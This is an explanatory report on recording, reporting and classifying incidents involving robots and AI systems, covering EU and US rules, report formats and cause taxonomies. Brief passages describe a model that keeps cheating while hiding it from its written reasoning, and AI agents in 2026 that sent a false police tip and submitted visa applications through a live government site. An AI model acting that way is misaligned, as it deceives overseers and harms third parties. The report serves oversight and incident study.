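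The ethical black box can record much more, including camera pictures, sound, commanded and actual movements, and the robot's decisions with reasons. But nearly all of these fields are optional, so a robot could comply by storing little more than times, entry sizes and checksums. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed what to record, how often and over what period as research questions, and the draft gives only tentative answers. It suggests recording movements and short-range sensors every two seconds and a picture every ten. The warehouse robot would travel 20 metres between pictures, and its stop took only 2.3 seconds, so the recorder could easily miss the sheet. The draft is for social robots, many of which move more slowly, and designers can choose higher rates.

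IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators. A buyer can therefore ask for a certain level in a contract. The standard does not provide a common file format, so the manufacturer and the investigators have to agree on one.

Mock accidents are an inexpensive way to test whether investigators can use the data a machine records. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their accounts with data from an ethical black box. A warehouse could run the same exercise with its own robots and find fields missing from their records before anyone gets hurt.

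### Logging duties in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions notes that a correction moved the date from 14 January. The regulation contains several recording duties:

- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.
- The manufacturer must enable a log of interventions and of uploaded versions of safety software, covering five years after each upload.
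- Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy must be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year.

The first two would reveal little about the printed sheet, because nobody touched the robot's software. The third is more relevant, but it does not specify pictures, scores or a recording rate. Manufacturers may also dispute whether a model that stops learning before delivery counts as "self-evolving". The five-year and one-year logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so these clauses give an injured worker no right to the data.

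The EU AI Act has broader logging rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires that such systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation using the system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. But most of these rules no longer apply directly to machinery, as the law firm Cooley explains, because of an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendment, also postponed the high-risk rules:

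| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

A surgical robot could therefore fall directly under the AI Act's logging rules, while the warehouse robot would have to meet whatever the European Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation. Those additions must reflect Articles 12 and 19. The amendment does not list Article 26, so it does not require the Commission to carry over the warehouse company's duty to keep the logs. Cars and aircraft have their own sector rules. For aviation, lawmakers must take the AI Act's technical requirements "into account", a weaker duty than reflecting them.

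Ståhl and Romani object that workers have no firm guarantee of these protections until the Commission acts. In the meantime, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that their machines comply, but those standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. ISO/IEC 24970, a draft standard on AI system logging, covers general logging capabilities and an information model for events. It is for all AI systems, so a robot maker would still have to decide how many seconds of lidar data to keep.

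### Privacy, storage and secrecy

A robot that records enough to reconstruct its accidents can also film the people working near it all day. The rolling buffer limits this because the recorder overwrites most pictures within seconds. The saved files are more sensitive, since many stops happen because someone is nearby. Sidhu and colleagues note that people can sometimes be identified even after an organisation removes names from its data. Blurring faces protects privacy but changes the picture, so engineers can no longer reproduce exactly what the model did. The operator could keep an encrypted original for investigators and use a blurred copy for everything else.

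Workers may also fear that the recordings will be used against them. Aviation reduces this fear by separating safety investigations from blame. Winfield and colleagues report that investigators of major air accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Without a similar rule in warehouses, workers might avoid pressing the record button after a near miss.

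Storage is limited, so the designer must choose what to keep. The warehouse robot's camera would produce about 1.8 terabytes of uncompressed pictures in an eight-hour shift, while ten one-minute recordings take up 37 gigabytes. Saving one random minute an hour as well would add 30 gigabytes per shift and give engineers some chance of finding times when the robot should have stopped but didn't.

Manufacturers may refuse to share logs that reveal how their software works, as Cruise did when it blacked out parts of its collision-detection logic. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep and give to investigators on request. An independent laboratory could also run the model on the saved pictures and publish the result without releasing the model.

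Recording a neural network's internal activity would take a lot of storage and is often unnecessary, because engineers can usually recompute it later from the exact inputs, the model, its settings and anything it had stored from earlier pictures. A small record of the original output is still useful, because a different output when the computation is rerun may point to a hardware fault.

Interpreting the activity is harder, because it consists of a very large number of values and usually no single one corresponds to "pallet" or "empty floor". Engineers can cover parts of the printed sheet to find out which part changes the label, but this does not explain why the model learned to respond to it. Some newer robots also write out a plan before they act, but training can make the plan misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating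 in its reasoning. This can lead a model to keep cheating without writing about it. An investigator should therefore treat a robot's written reasons as another output to test against the sensor data.

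## Report formats and legal duties to report

Most of what a machine records stays with the company that runs it. Authorities and public databases receive only a report, usually a form with fixed fields, and the company often has no duty to send one. For example, the forms have no fields for much of what the warehouse robot recorded when it stopped in front of a pallet hidden by a printed sheet. Few laws would require the warehouse to report that stop, because nobody got hurt.

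### The OECD, ETSI and ISO formats

The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. To choose its fields, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, 2025) gathered 88 candidates from four sources: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

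Seven of the resulting 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity of the harm and its type. The OECD wants anyone to be able to file a report. A pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot can describe what happened but won't know the software version, so that field is optional. Perset and colleagues suggest that policymakers could ask people with privileged access for more information, including causes.

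ETSI, a European standards body, turned the framework into a machine-readable format in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a shared directory for finding incident databases and related resources. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) describes the report itself, which ETSI calls the common container. The container has 30 fields, made up of the OECD's 29 and a version number. The version number is mandatory, as are the seven fields the OECD requires.

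The OECD also asked ISO and the IEC to make the framework an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by the project editor, Garris, describes a working draft that has 36 fields and is meant to stay compatible with the OECD's version. The target date is 19 October 2027. Garris lists the reporting schemes the project had compared with the draft so far, which cover cybersecurity, medical devices, consumer products and AI laws. None is for vehicles, aircraft or industrial machinery, although the committee still has time to add one.

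### What the forms leave out

The table compares the warehouse robot's record with the fields that the OECD framework and the ETSI container share:

| Fact in the robot's record | Nearest field | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the first abnormal reading, the trigger and the standstill | Date of first known occurrence | No |
| Software and model version | Name and version of the AI system | No |
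| Whether the robot was within its operating domain | None | |
| Monitor that fired, with its score and threshold | None | |
| Camera pictures and lidar data | Supporting material | Yes |
| Safe state reached, and how long it took | None | |
| Who allowed the restart, and with what limits | None | |
| Tests that reproduced the failure | Steps to reproduce the incident | No |

A reporter can put the missing facts in the description, or link to the robot's log as supporting material. But an analyst who wants to know how many robots stopped because of an unfamiliar image would have to read every report, and would find only what the reporters chose to mention. Cruise, for example, used the phrase "minimal risk condition" and left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. A field for what the car did between the first impact and its final stop would have made a missing answer easy to notice,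 though it would not have made the company candid.

The field closest to a safe state is "action taken", which offers four choices: prevention, mitigation, ceasing and remediation. ETSI's written specification also allows free text, but the accompanying schema, which software would use to check a report, lists only the four. It is unclear whether the field covers the machine's own response or only what people did afterwards. If it covers both, "mitigation" could describe an emergency stop, a pullover, a speed limit imposed the next day, or the manoeuvre in which the Cruise car dragged a woman along the road.

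The mandatory field for the AI system's relationship to the incident has no option for "unknown". A company that reports within days may not know whether the AI caused the event, so it would have to guess or choose "other" and explain. ETSI's schema has neither "unknown" nor "other".

Some of the problems are simple mistakes that ETSI can correct in the next version. Its severity list includes "incident" twice, one apparently in place of the OECD's "disaster". The published schema also lacks several commas, so standard software would reject it before checking any reports.

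Adding the missing fields will take more work, but ETSI's design allows for it. The directory can point to many kinds of container, and ETSI has already planned a separate one for security. A container for moving machines could add the intended safe state, the state reached, the monitor that fired, the times, and whether the stop was correct, false, late or not yet classified. Extra fields usually discourage people from reporting, but the robot's recorder could fill in most of these automatically, leaving a person to judge whether the stop was correct.

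### Whether a safe stop counts as an incident

Suppose the delivery robot brakes just short of the man tying his shoelace. Nobody is harmed, so in the OECD's terms this is at most a hazard, not an incident, although the OECD's form can be used to report both. The EU AI Act would not require a report of this near miss, because it requires reports only of a "serious incident", which must have led to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law.

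ISO's draft has a broader definition, which Garris gives as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", with a note that this includes near misses. Under this definition, the robot's stop would be an incident. The definition alone would not require anyone to report it, because the draft does not cover when to report an incident, who must report it or to whom.

The choice of definition has a large effect on what a regulator can learn. Take a fleet of 1,000 delivery robots, each working ten hours a day, with the monitor from the earlier example. They meet one hazard per 10,000 hours, detect 99% of hazards and make one false stop per 100 hours. In a year they would produce about:

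- 4 missed stops, some of which injure somebody
- 361 stops for a real hazard
- 36,500 false stops

Under a rule that covers only actual harm, the regulator would receive at most four reports of missed stops. Without reports of the 361 successful stops, it could not tell whether the robots had faced 365 hazards and stopped for nearly all of them, or had faced eight and failed to stop for half.

But the operator can't pick out those 361 without reviewing nearly 37,000 recordings, or about 100 a day. Many of the false stops might also fall under ISO's definition, since a robot that brakes for no reason can trip the person behind it. Requiring a form for every stop would waste effort. A regulator could instead ask for individual reports of harm, a monthly count of all stops, and an independent review of a random sample.

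A safe stop can also cause harm. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient gets worse, the OECD's definition covers the event because it includes indirect harm. The OECD's form also lists emergency services among critical functions. The AI Act would cover serious harm to the patient, but a blocked street that clears within the hour is probably not an "irreversible" disruption. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism that many terms in the Act's definition are vague or undefined.

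### The European Union's duties

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority. The latest permitted time depends on what happened:

| Event | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
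| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider should report sooner if it has already established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A technician who installed new software on the evening of a serious accident could therefore put the provider in breach.

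These deadlines have little practical effect in December 2026. The July amendment to the Act did not postpone Article 73, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, probably no provider has to report anything under Article 73.

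Even after its reporting duties start, Article 73 will not cover most of the machines that need a safe state. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products with their own EU legislation, such as cars, drones, trains and, since the amendment, machinery, and Article 73 is not one of them. It covers medical devices only for infringements of fundamental-rights law, so a surgical robot that injures a patient falls under the reporting rules for medical devices instead. From December 2027, Article 73 could cover an AI safety component that helps manage road traffic.

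The European Commission has drafted guidance on Article 73, with definitions, examples and a report template. It consulted on the draft until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The guidance can clarify what "serious harm" means, but it can't extend the article to a warehouse robot.

A different law applies if somebody hacks the robot. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours. A manufacturer might have a day to report a collision caused by hacking, but no AI-specific duty to report the same collision if low sun caused it. The 24 hours start when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation, so a manufacturer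 that has not investigated the cause may never report it. Lawyers could also argue about whether using a printed sheet to fool the camera counts as exploiting a vulnerability.

### Duties in the United States

The main federal duty for driverless cars is a standing order that the road safety regulator NHTSA first issued in 2021. It covers crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Two state laws cover the developers of the largest AI models:

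| Rule | Event | Deadline | Start of this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | Serious crash, for example one that kills someone or hits a pedestrian | 5 days | June 2025, replacing a one-day limit |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | January 2027 |

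NHTSA's order requires a company to report a crash if another driver rear-ends a robotaxi that stopped for no reason and someone goes to hospital. The company doesn't have to report the stop if the other driver swerves in time. It also doesn't have to report a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching it.

Under California's rules, the state's Public Utilities Commission collects data on long robotaxi stops, even when the car hits nothing. Waymo treats this data in its quarterly reports as confidential.

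Since July 2026, a California law has also allowed police officers to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. When an officer sees the violation, the notice creates a record that the company did not write.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply much more narrowly than their broad terms suggest, and neither would cover an ordinary warehouse accident. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than a delivery robot's vision model needs. It could apply to a robot that ran on such a model, because the critical safety incidents it defines include a loss of control of the model that causes death or injury.

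The company that knows about an accident may not be the one that has to report it. One company may train the model, another may build the robot, and a third may run it in a warehouse. Under the AI Act, the company using a high-risk system must inform the system's provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its announcement *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the US standards agency NIST lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among its areas for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's term for AI.)

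### When the clock starts

Reporting deadlines that run from discovery do not limit how long an incident can go unnoticed, as AI agents that escaped their tests in 2026 showed. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October. A 24-hour deadline would not have shortened the two months in which nobody noticed the tip. Another Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live government website. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an earlier incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act, but that future ones may not be.

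In October the White House's AI task force announced that companies must disclose such incidents at once and remedy any harm. It put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a report that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties. NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer explains that these practices also cover near misses and call for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a system resumes operation. GovAI, a research organisation, had also recommended that reporting schemes include near misses and encourage early, candid reports.

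The agencies' definition of a "control incident" depends on the cause. It covers an agent whose significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's controls, unless an attacker primarily directed those actions. That distinction is useful for analysis but awkward for a first report, when the company may not know whether an attacker was involved. For robots, a rule based on the outcome would be easier to apply. A company can establish within hours that a robot hit somebody or blocked an exit, and can add the cause once it knows it.

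Late discovery is a bigger problem for missed stops than for crashes. A robot that passes 20 centimetres from a child without braking may save no recording, so the company never learns of the incident and the reporting deadline never starts. A duty to report what the company knows therefore needs to come with a duty to look for missed stops, for example by checking random samples of ordinary driving.

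### Mandatory or confidential reporting

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that companies with the worst safety problems have the least reason to disclose them voluntarily. A regulator also needs names, places and software versions to order a recall or suspend a permit. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in clusters, and a regulator with only an anonymous account of one such event would not have known which fleet to take off the freeway.

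Mandatory reports can still reveal very little, as Cruise's did. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next accident. So a company's lawyers will want to keep it short. The penalties Cruise paid may deter false reports, but they don't give companies a reason to volunteer more than the form requires.

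Aviation has a confidential scheme to deal with this problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and works like this:

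1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends a report to NASA, which cannot take away anyone's licence.
2. NASA's analysts read it, call the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove anything that could identify the people involved.
3. They alert the aviation regulator to urgent hazards and add anonymous reports to a public database.
4. The regulator does not use the report to punish the reporter. It usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

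The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, which have separate reporting rules. Aviation therefore uses mandatory reports for accidents and confidential reports to learn about events that could have become accidents.

A similar scheme for robots could collect accounts that never reach a company's official report, since workers would not have to persuade a manager or a lawyer first. A remote assistant might describe a robotaxi that edged towards a closed lane, or a warehouse worker might report that a robot had begun to brake later than it used to.

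But voluntary reports cannot measure how often something happens. If reports of late braking double, the brakes may be getting worse, or workers may be more willing to report. The mandatory monthly count of stops would help an analyst tell which is happening.

A company is also harder to protect than a pilot. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the regulator can promise not to take it away. A robotaxi company also fears lawsuits, so lawmakers would have to limit the use of its reports in court. Injured people could reasonably object that this deprives them of evidence. As a compromise, lawmakers could protect the company's written analysis of what went wrong but leave the logs, videos and maintenance records available to the court.

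A report can also be both mandatory and confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires the state to publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage franker reports, but it can also keep information from others who need it. San Francisco's fire department, for example, can't see the details of Waymo's long stops. A regulator could share such details with emergency services without publishing them.

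Reports are hard to keep anonymous when only a few companies operate a type of machine. If a report describes a driverless taxi on a Californian freeway, readers can probably guess whose it was even after NASA's analysts have removed the name. A scheme that pools reports on cars, drones and warehouse robots from several countries would hide the source better, but its analysts would need to remove more detail from reports about unusual machines.

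## Root-cause categories and how reliably they are assigned

A regulator with 10,000 incident reports has to sort them before it can learn much from them. Sorting by cause is the most useful for prevention but difficult, because the cause is often the last thing anyone learns about an incident. Researchers have proposed several sets of cause categories for AI incidents, and aviation has had one since 2000. These sets differ in what they count as a cause, and two people using the same set may still choose different labels.

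### The main schemes

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI, many of them known only from news reports. It contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to a count cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). One of the schemes its editors use is Goals, Methods and Failures (described on the database's *GMF* page), in which an annotator labels what the system was for (such as autonomous driving), what technology it used (such as a convolutional neural network) and what technical failure caused the harm.

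Each label is either "known", meaning it almost certainly applies, or "potential", meaning it probably does. The annotator also attaches the supporting passage from the report so that others can check the label. This works well for news stories, which rarely include technical details.

The most common known failure is "generalization failure", in which a model does badly on inputs unlike its training data. Annotators labelled it as known in 68 incidents and as potential in 24. "Limited dataset" is the most common potential failure, with 26 incidents, but it is not among the five most common known failures. A likely reason is that a journalist can find out that a car did not recognise a pedestrian, but only the developer can check whether the training data contained enough pedestrians.

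A scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository is much simpler. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* gives its three parts:

- Entity: human, AI or other
- Intent: intentional, unintentional or other
- Timing: before deployment, after deployment or other

These choices allow only 27 combinations, so coding is quick, but the result is too coarse to guide a repair. Suppose one delivery robot hits somebody because its camera images arrived late, and another does so because its training data contained no sunsets. Both would probably be coded as "AI, unintentional, after deployment", although the first needs faster software and the second needs more training.

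Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the standard fields of the AI Incident Database with those of the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. Neither had a field for the cause, the severity or the software version. (Goals, Methods and Failures does cover causes, but as an optional addition.) Their own schema has 30 fields, including one for "root causes or contributing factors". For telecoms and energy networks, they divide causes into four groups:

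- AI misconfiguration, such as wrong resource settings
- Predictive maintenance error, such as a missed maintenance alert
- Security vulnerability, such as an AI weakness that somebody exploited
- Human-related AI errors, such as design flaws and poor oversight

This list has no obvious category for cases where a correctly configured model is given an image it can't handle. A coder could call that a design flaw, but the list counts design flaws as human error, along with a technician's carelessness. The field also combines root causes and contributing factors, so an analyst cannot tell which the coder meant.

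For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, Ezell and colleagues arrange causes in a chain. It starts with system factors, which come from the agent's design and training, and contextual factors, which come from the task, the tools and the information available. These can lead to a cognitive error, in which the agent misperceives something, misunderstands it, makes a bad decision or carries out an action wrongly.

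The chain also suits robots. In the earlier example, the warehouse robot mistook a pallet behind a printed sheet for empty floor, which was a cognitive error. The sheet was a contextual factor, and the lack of similar patterns in the training data was a system factor. Some factors belong in more than one group, and Ezell and colleagues accept this as long as it helps investigators find something to fix. That is sensible when studying one incident, but it makes statistics less reliable, because two coders may put the same fact in different groups.

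Their framework draws on methods for studying human error, such as aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It has four levels:

| HFACS level | Example from the Uber crash in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The operator was looking at her phone |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | She had little to do while the car drove itself |
| Unsafe supervision | Uber did not properly oversee its operators |
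| Organisational influences | Uber had assessed the risks of testing poorly |

A coder who uses all four levels is less likely to stop at the operator's mistake. But HFACS classifies human factors and has no level for the machine's own behaviour. Uber's one-second suppression of braking would appear only as a decision by the company that designed it.

### Attacks as a category

"Adversarial attack" fits poorly in a list of technical causes because it describes what somebody did on purpose, rather than a weakness in a model, as "generalization failure" does. An attacker generally needs a weakness to exploit, so the same event can be both an adversarial attack and a generalization failure.

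The schemes handle this differently. The table shows how a coder might classify the warehouse robot's stop if the sheet was ordinary packaging, and if somebody had designed it to hide the pallet:

| Scheme | Ordinary packaging | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Generalization failure | Generalization failure |
| MIT | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment |
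| Agarwal and Nene | Human-related AI error (design flaw) | Security vulnerability |
| Ezell and colleagues | Training gap, unclear surroundings, misperception | Training gap, manipulated surroundings, misperception |
| HFACS | Somebody left a pallet in the aisle | The same, with no clear place for an outsider's attack |

With Agarwal and Nene's list, the label changes completely even though the model's mistake is the same. The AI Vulnerability Database, which Krawczyk and colleagues describe, similarly lists "adversarial example" under security and poor generalisation to unfamiliar inputs under performance.

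Even in an attack, the model's weakness is a root cause, because fixing it would prevent a repeat. Arresting the attacker would not stop someone else from printing the same pattern. A record that lists only "attack" as the cause therefore omits the weakness, which engineers can fix.

Extra information about attacks is still worth collecting. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, a post on the OECD's website, gives the example of a camera that fails to recognise people with certain facial features. If those people are harmed as a result, it is a safety problem. If burglars alter their faces to evade the same camera, a security team also has to know how easy the trick is, how many people know about it, and whether other products use the same components.

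The answers affect what the company should publish. If attackers already know about a weakness, a public warning helps everyone else protect themselves. If hardly anyone knows, it may be safer to keep the weakness secret until the company has fixed it. For example, it is safe to share a picture of the low sun that blinded a delivery robot, but unsafe to share a printable pattern that stops a machine from detecting pallets.

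The post also warns against applying security rules to every incident. If reporters have to answer questions about attacks when a robot injures somebody by accident, they may neglect more important facts. The post recommends either extra fields for security incidents or a separate process for them, with a clear way to transfer an incident to that process when somebody suspects an attack.

Separate processes have their own risk, because somebody has to choose one before the cause is known. If a supervisor treats the warehouse stop as only a safety matter, the sheet may have been thrown away before the security team hears about the stop. Both processes should therefore preserve the same evidence at first, even if they later have different rules on who may see it.

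ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026) acknowledges a "basic bifurcation" between the needs of safety and security. To address this, ETSI plans to add a security container to the common container for general reports. The two parts of the standard that ETSI published in March 2026 name the security container but do not list its fields.

The common container is a poor substitute. ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026) lists "overreliance and intentional misuse" as a single option for the AI system's relationship to the incident, so a driver who trusts the car too much and a saboteur would get the same code. An optional field called "intentionality" covers incidents linked to an AI system in an "unintended or wrongful way". A "yes" in its yes-or-no part could mean an accident or an attack, and only the free text can show which.

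### Separate fields for intent and weakness

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a detailed format for AI security incidents. They interviewed twelve experts in industry about what such a report should contain, combined the answers with existing documentation for AI models, and arrived at more than 25 questions. Several of them separate facts that a single list of causes would mix:

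| Field | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Root cause | The design choice or property of the system that made the attack possible |
| Malicious intent | Whether there is evidence that somebody caused the incident on purpose |
| Attack type | For example, changing the model's input or poisoning its training data |
| Security measures | What was in place, and whether the attacker got round it |
| Fail-safe measures | For example, handing control to a person |

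Here the root cause is always a property of the system, even when there was an attacker. In one example, an attacker collected enough of a model's answers to copy it. The root cause is that the service let users send unlimited queries.

The field for malicious intent is especially important because their definition of an AI security incident does not mention an attacker. It covers harmful events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and integrity includes accuracy. Read literally, the definition could include a robot that hits somebody because of sun glare. The intent field distinguishes this kind of accident from an attack in which someone deliberately blinds the robot with a laser.

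The format has limits for machines in the physical world. It does not yet handle AI systems with several models, and many robots have one model for vision and another for planning. It also has no field for how confident the reporter is in each answer. Goals, Methods and Failures has that feature but no separate field for intent, so a good format for robots could combine the two:

1. Intent: none found, unknown, suspected, confirmed or rejected.
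2. Weakness: what in the machine or its surroundings made the event possible.
3. Safeguards: which ones worked and which failed.
4. Confidence: known or potential, given separately for the weakness and the safeguards.

Investigators record "rejected" rather than "none found" only if somebody had suspected an attack. "Unknown" means that nobody has looked yet.

The main advantage of recording attacks and model weaknesses in separate fields, rather than choosing one cause from a single list, is that analysts can compare counts over time. Suppose a model misreads printed patterns 100 times in one year, and attackers are responsible for 10 of those incidents. With a single list, coders record 10 attacks and 90 model weaknesses. The next year there are another 100 misreadings, but attackers are responsible for 30. The count of model weaknesses falls from 90 to 70, which looks like an improvement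 even though nobody has changed the model. With separate fields, coders record the weakness 100 times in both years, and the number of attacks rises from 10 to 30.

Each answer needs its own confidence rating because the evidence for each differs. Engineers can be certain that a pattern hides a pallet while knowing nothing about who hung it up. A single rating for the whole incident would understate confidence in the weakness or overstate confidence in the intent.

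Adding more fields could create more work and leave more blanks, and Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that some people will find their questions a bureaucratic burden. Evidence from the AI Incident Database supports this concern. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all its entries have basic facts, such as a title and a date, but that annotators fill in the optional classifications inconsistently. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has applied any one classification scheme to the whole database.

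Detailed coding also leaves few incidents in each combination of categories. Five values for intent, eight weaknesses, six safeguards, and two confidence levels each for weakness and safeguard would give 960 combinations, so most would be empty in a collection of a few hundred reports. Analysts can avoid this by counting one field at a time and combining two only when they have enough incidents. It would help to make intent and weakness mandatory but allow "unknown" for both, since "unknown" is more informative than a blank.

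The committee drafting ISO/IEC 25870, the planned international standard for AI incident reports, could add separate fields for intent and weakness without changing the rest of the form. The draft has a category of fields called "incident analysis", according to a presentation published by NIST. The largest category describes the harm.

### How often coders agree

Categories are useful for statistics only if different coders apply them similarly. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of incidents that two coders categorize the same way, but it can be misleading when a category is rare.

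Suppose two coders each read the same 100 reports and label five as attacks, but only two reports are on both lists. Their total agreement is 94%, because it includes the 92 reports that neither labels as an attack. They agree on only two of the eight reports that at least one of them labels as an attack.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Two coders who each picked five reports at random would agree on about 90.5% of the 100. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

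(94 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. No threshold is universally accepted, but a kappa of 0.37 would be a weak basis for claims about how often attacks happen.

Studies of how reliably people apply HFACS have produced conflicting results. Its developers, Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), reported a kappa of about 0.7 when coders classified the causes of commercial airline accidents. Ergai and colleagues (2016) had 125 safety professionals each classify 95 causal factors from real industrial accidents after a two-day course, and judged the results reliable. But Olsen and Shorrock (2010) found low agreement in three field studies of a version the Australian Defence Force used for air traffic control. Coders disagreed about both the broad and the detailed categories.

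The difference in tasks probably explains part of the conflict. In the two favourable studies, coders only had to label causal factors that somebody had already extracted. In the Australian studies, people worked with incident reports, which is closer to what the staff of an incident database do. Coders working from reports may disagree about which facts were causes before they even choose labels. A regulator should therefore test agreement on complete reports, with the kind of staff who will do the coding.

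There is less evidence for AI incidents. Three of the researchers who helped design the Bieringer format tried it on incidents from existing databases. They describe the results as "overall consistent" but give no kappa or percentage agreement. They disagreed about the type of harm, which two of them had less experience in classifying, and about whether an incident could affect other systems. People who hadn't helped design the format would probably agree less often.

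Some disagreement between coders arises because incident reports lack information. If a report says only that a robot "malfunctioned" near a shop, better training will not help coders determine why. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two classification schemes. They concluded that some uncertainty about causes, harm and technical details is unavoidable, and that databases should be designed to cope with it. The "known" and "potential" labels are one way to do this.

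Language models can classify reports much faster than people. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to apply the MIT scheme to the whole AI Incident Database. The tool works in two steps:

1. The model summarises the reports on an incident, identifies the harms and assigns the MIT categories, including entity, intent and timing.
2. In a separate request, it rates how severe each harm was. It receives only a structured description of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes.

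The tool also saves a short reason for each decision and a confidence rating for each incident. In spot-checks, its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. Mylius advises readers to treat the trends as illustrative. The checks did not produce an error rate for intent or any other cause category, and the severity figure cannot be used as one.

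Newer models may do better than the one Mylius used, but even a low error rate can distort the count of a rare cause. Suppose a database has 2,000 incidents, of which 20 are attacks, and a model classifies 95% of attacks and 95% of other incidents correctly. It labels 19 of the attacks correctly but also labels 99 other incidents as attacks, so the database appears to contain 118 attacks, nearly six times the true number.

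A person could remove most of the false ones by reviewing those 118 in a few days. The missed attack is harder to find because it is among the 1,882 incidents that the model classified as something else. Reviewing a random sample of those would give a rough idea of how many attacks the model misses.

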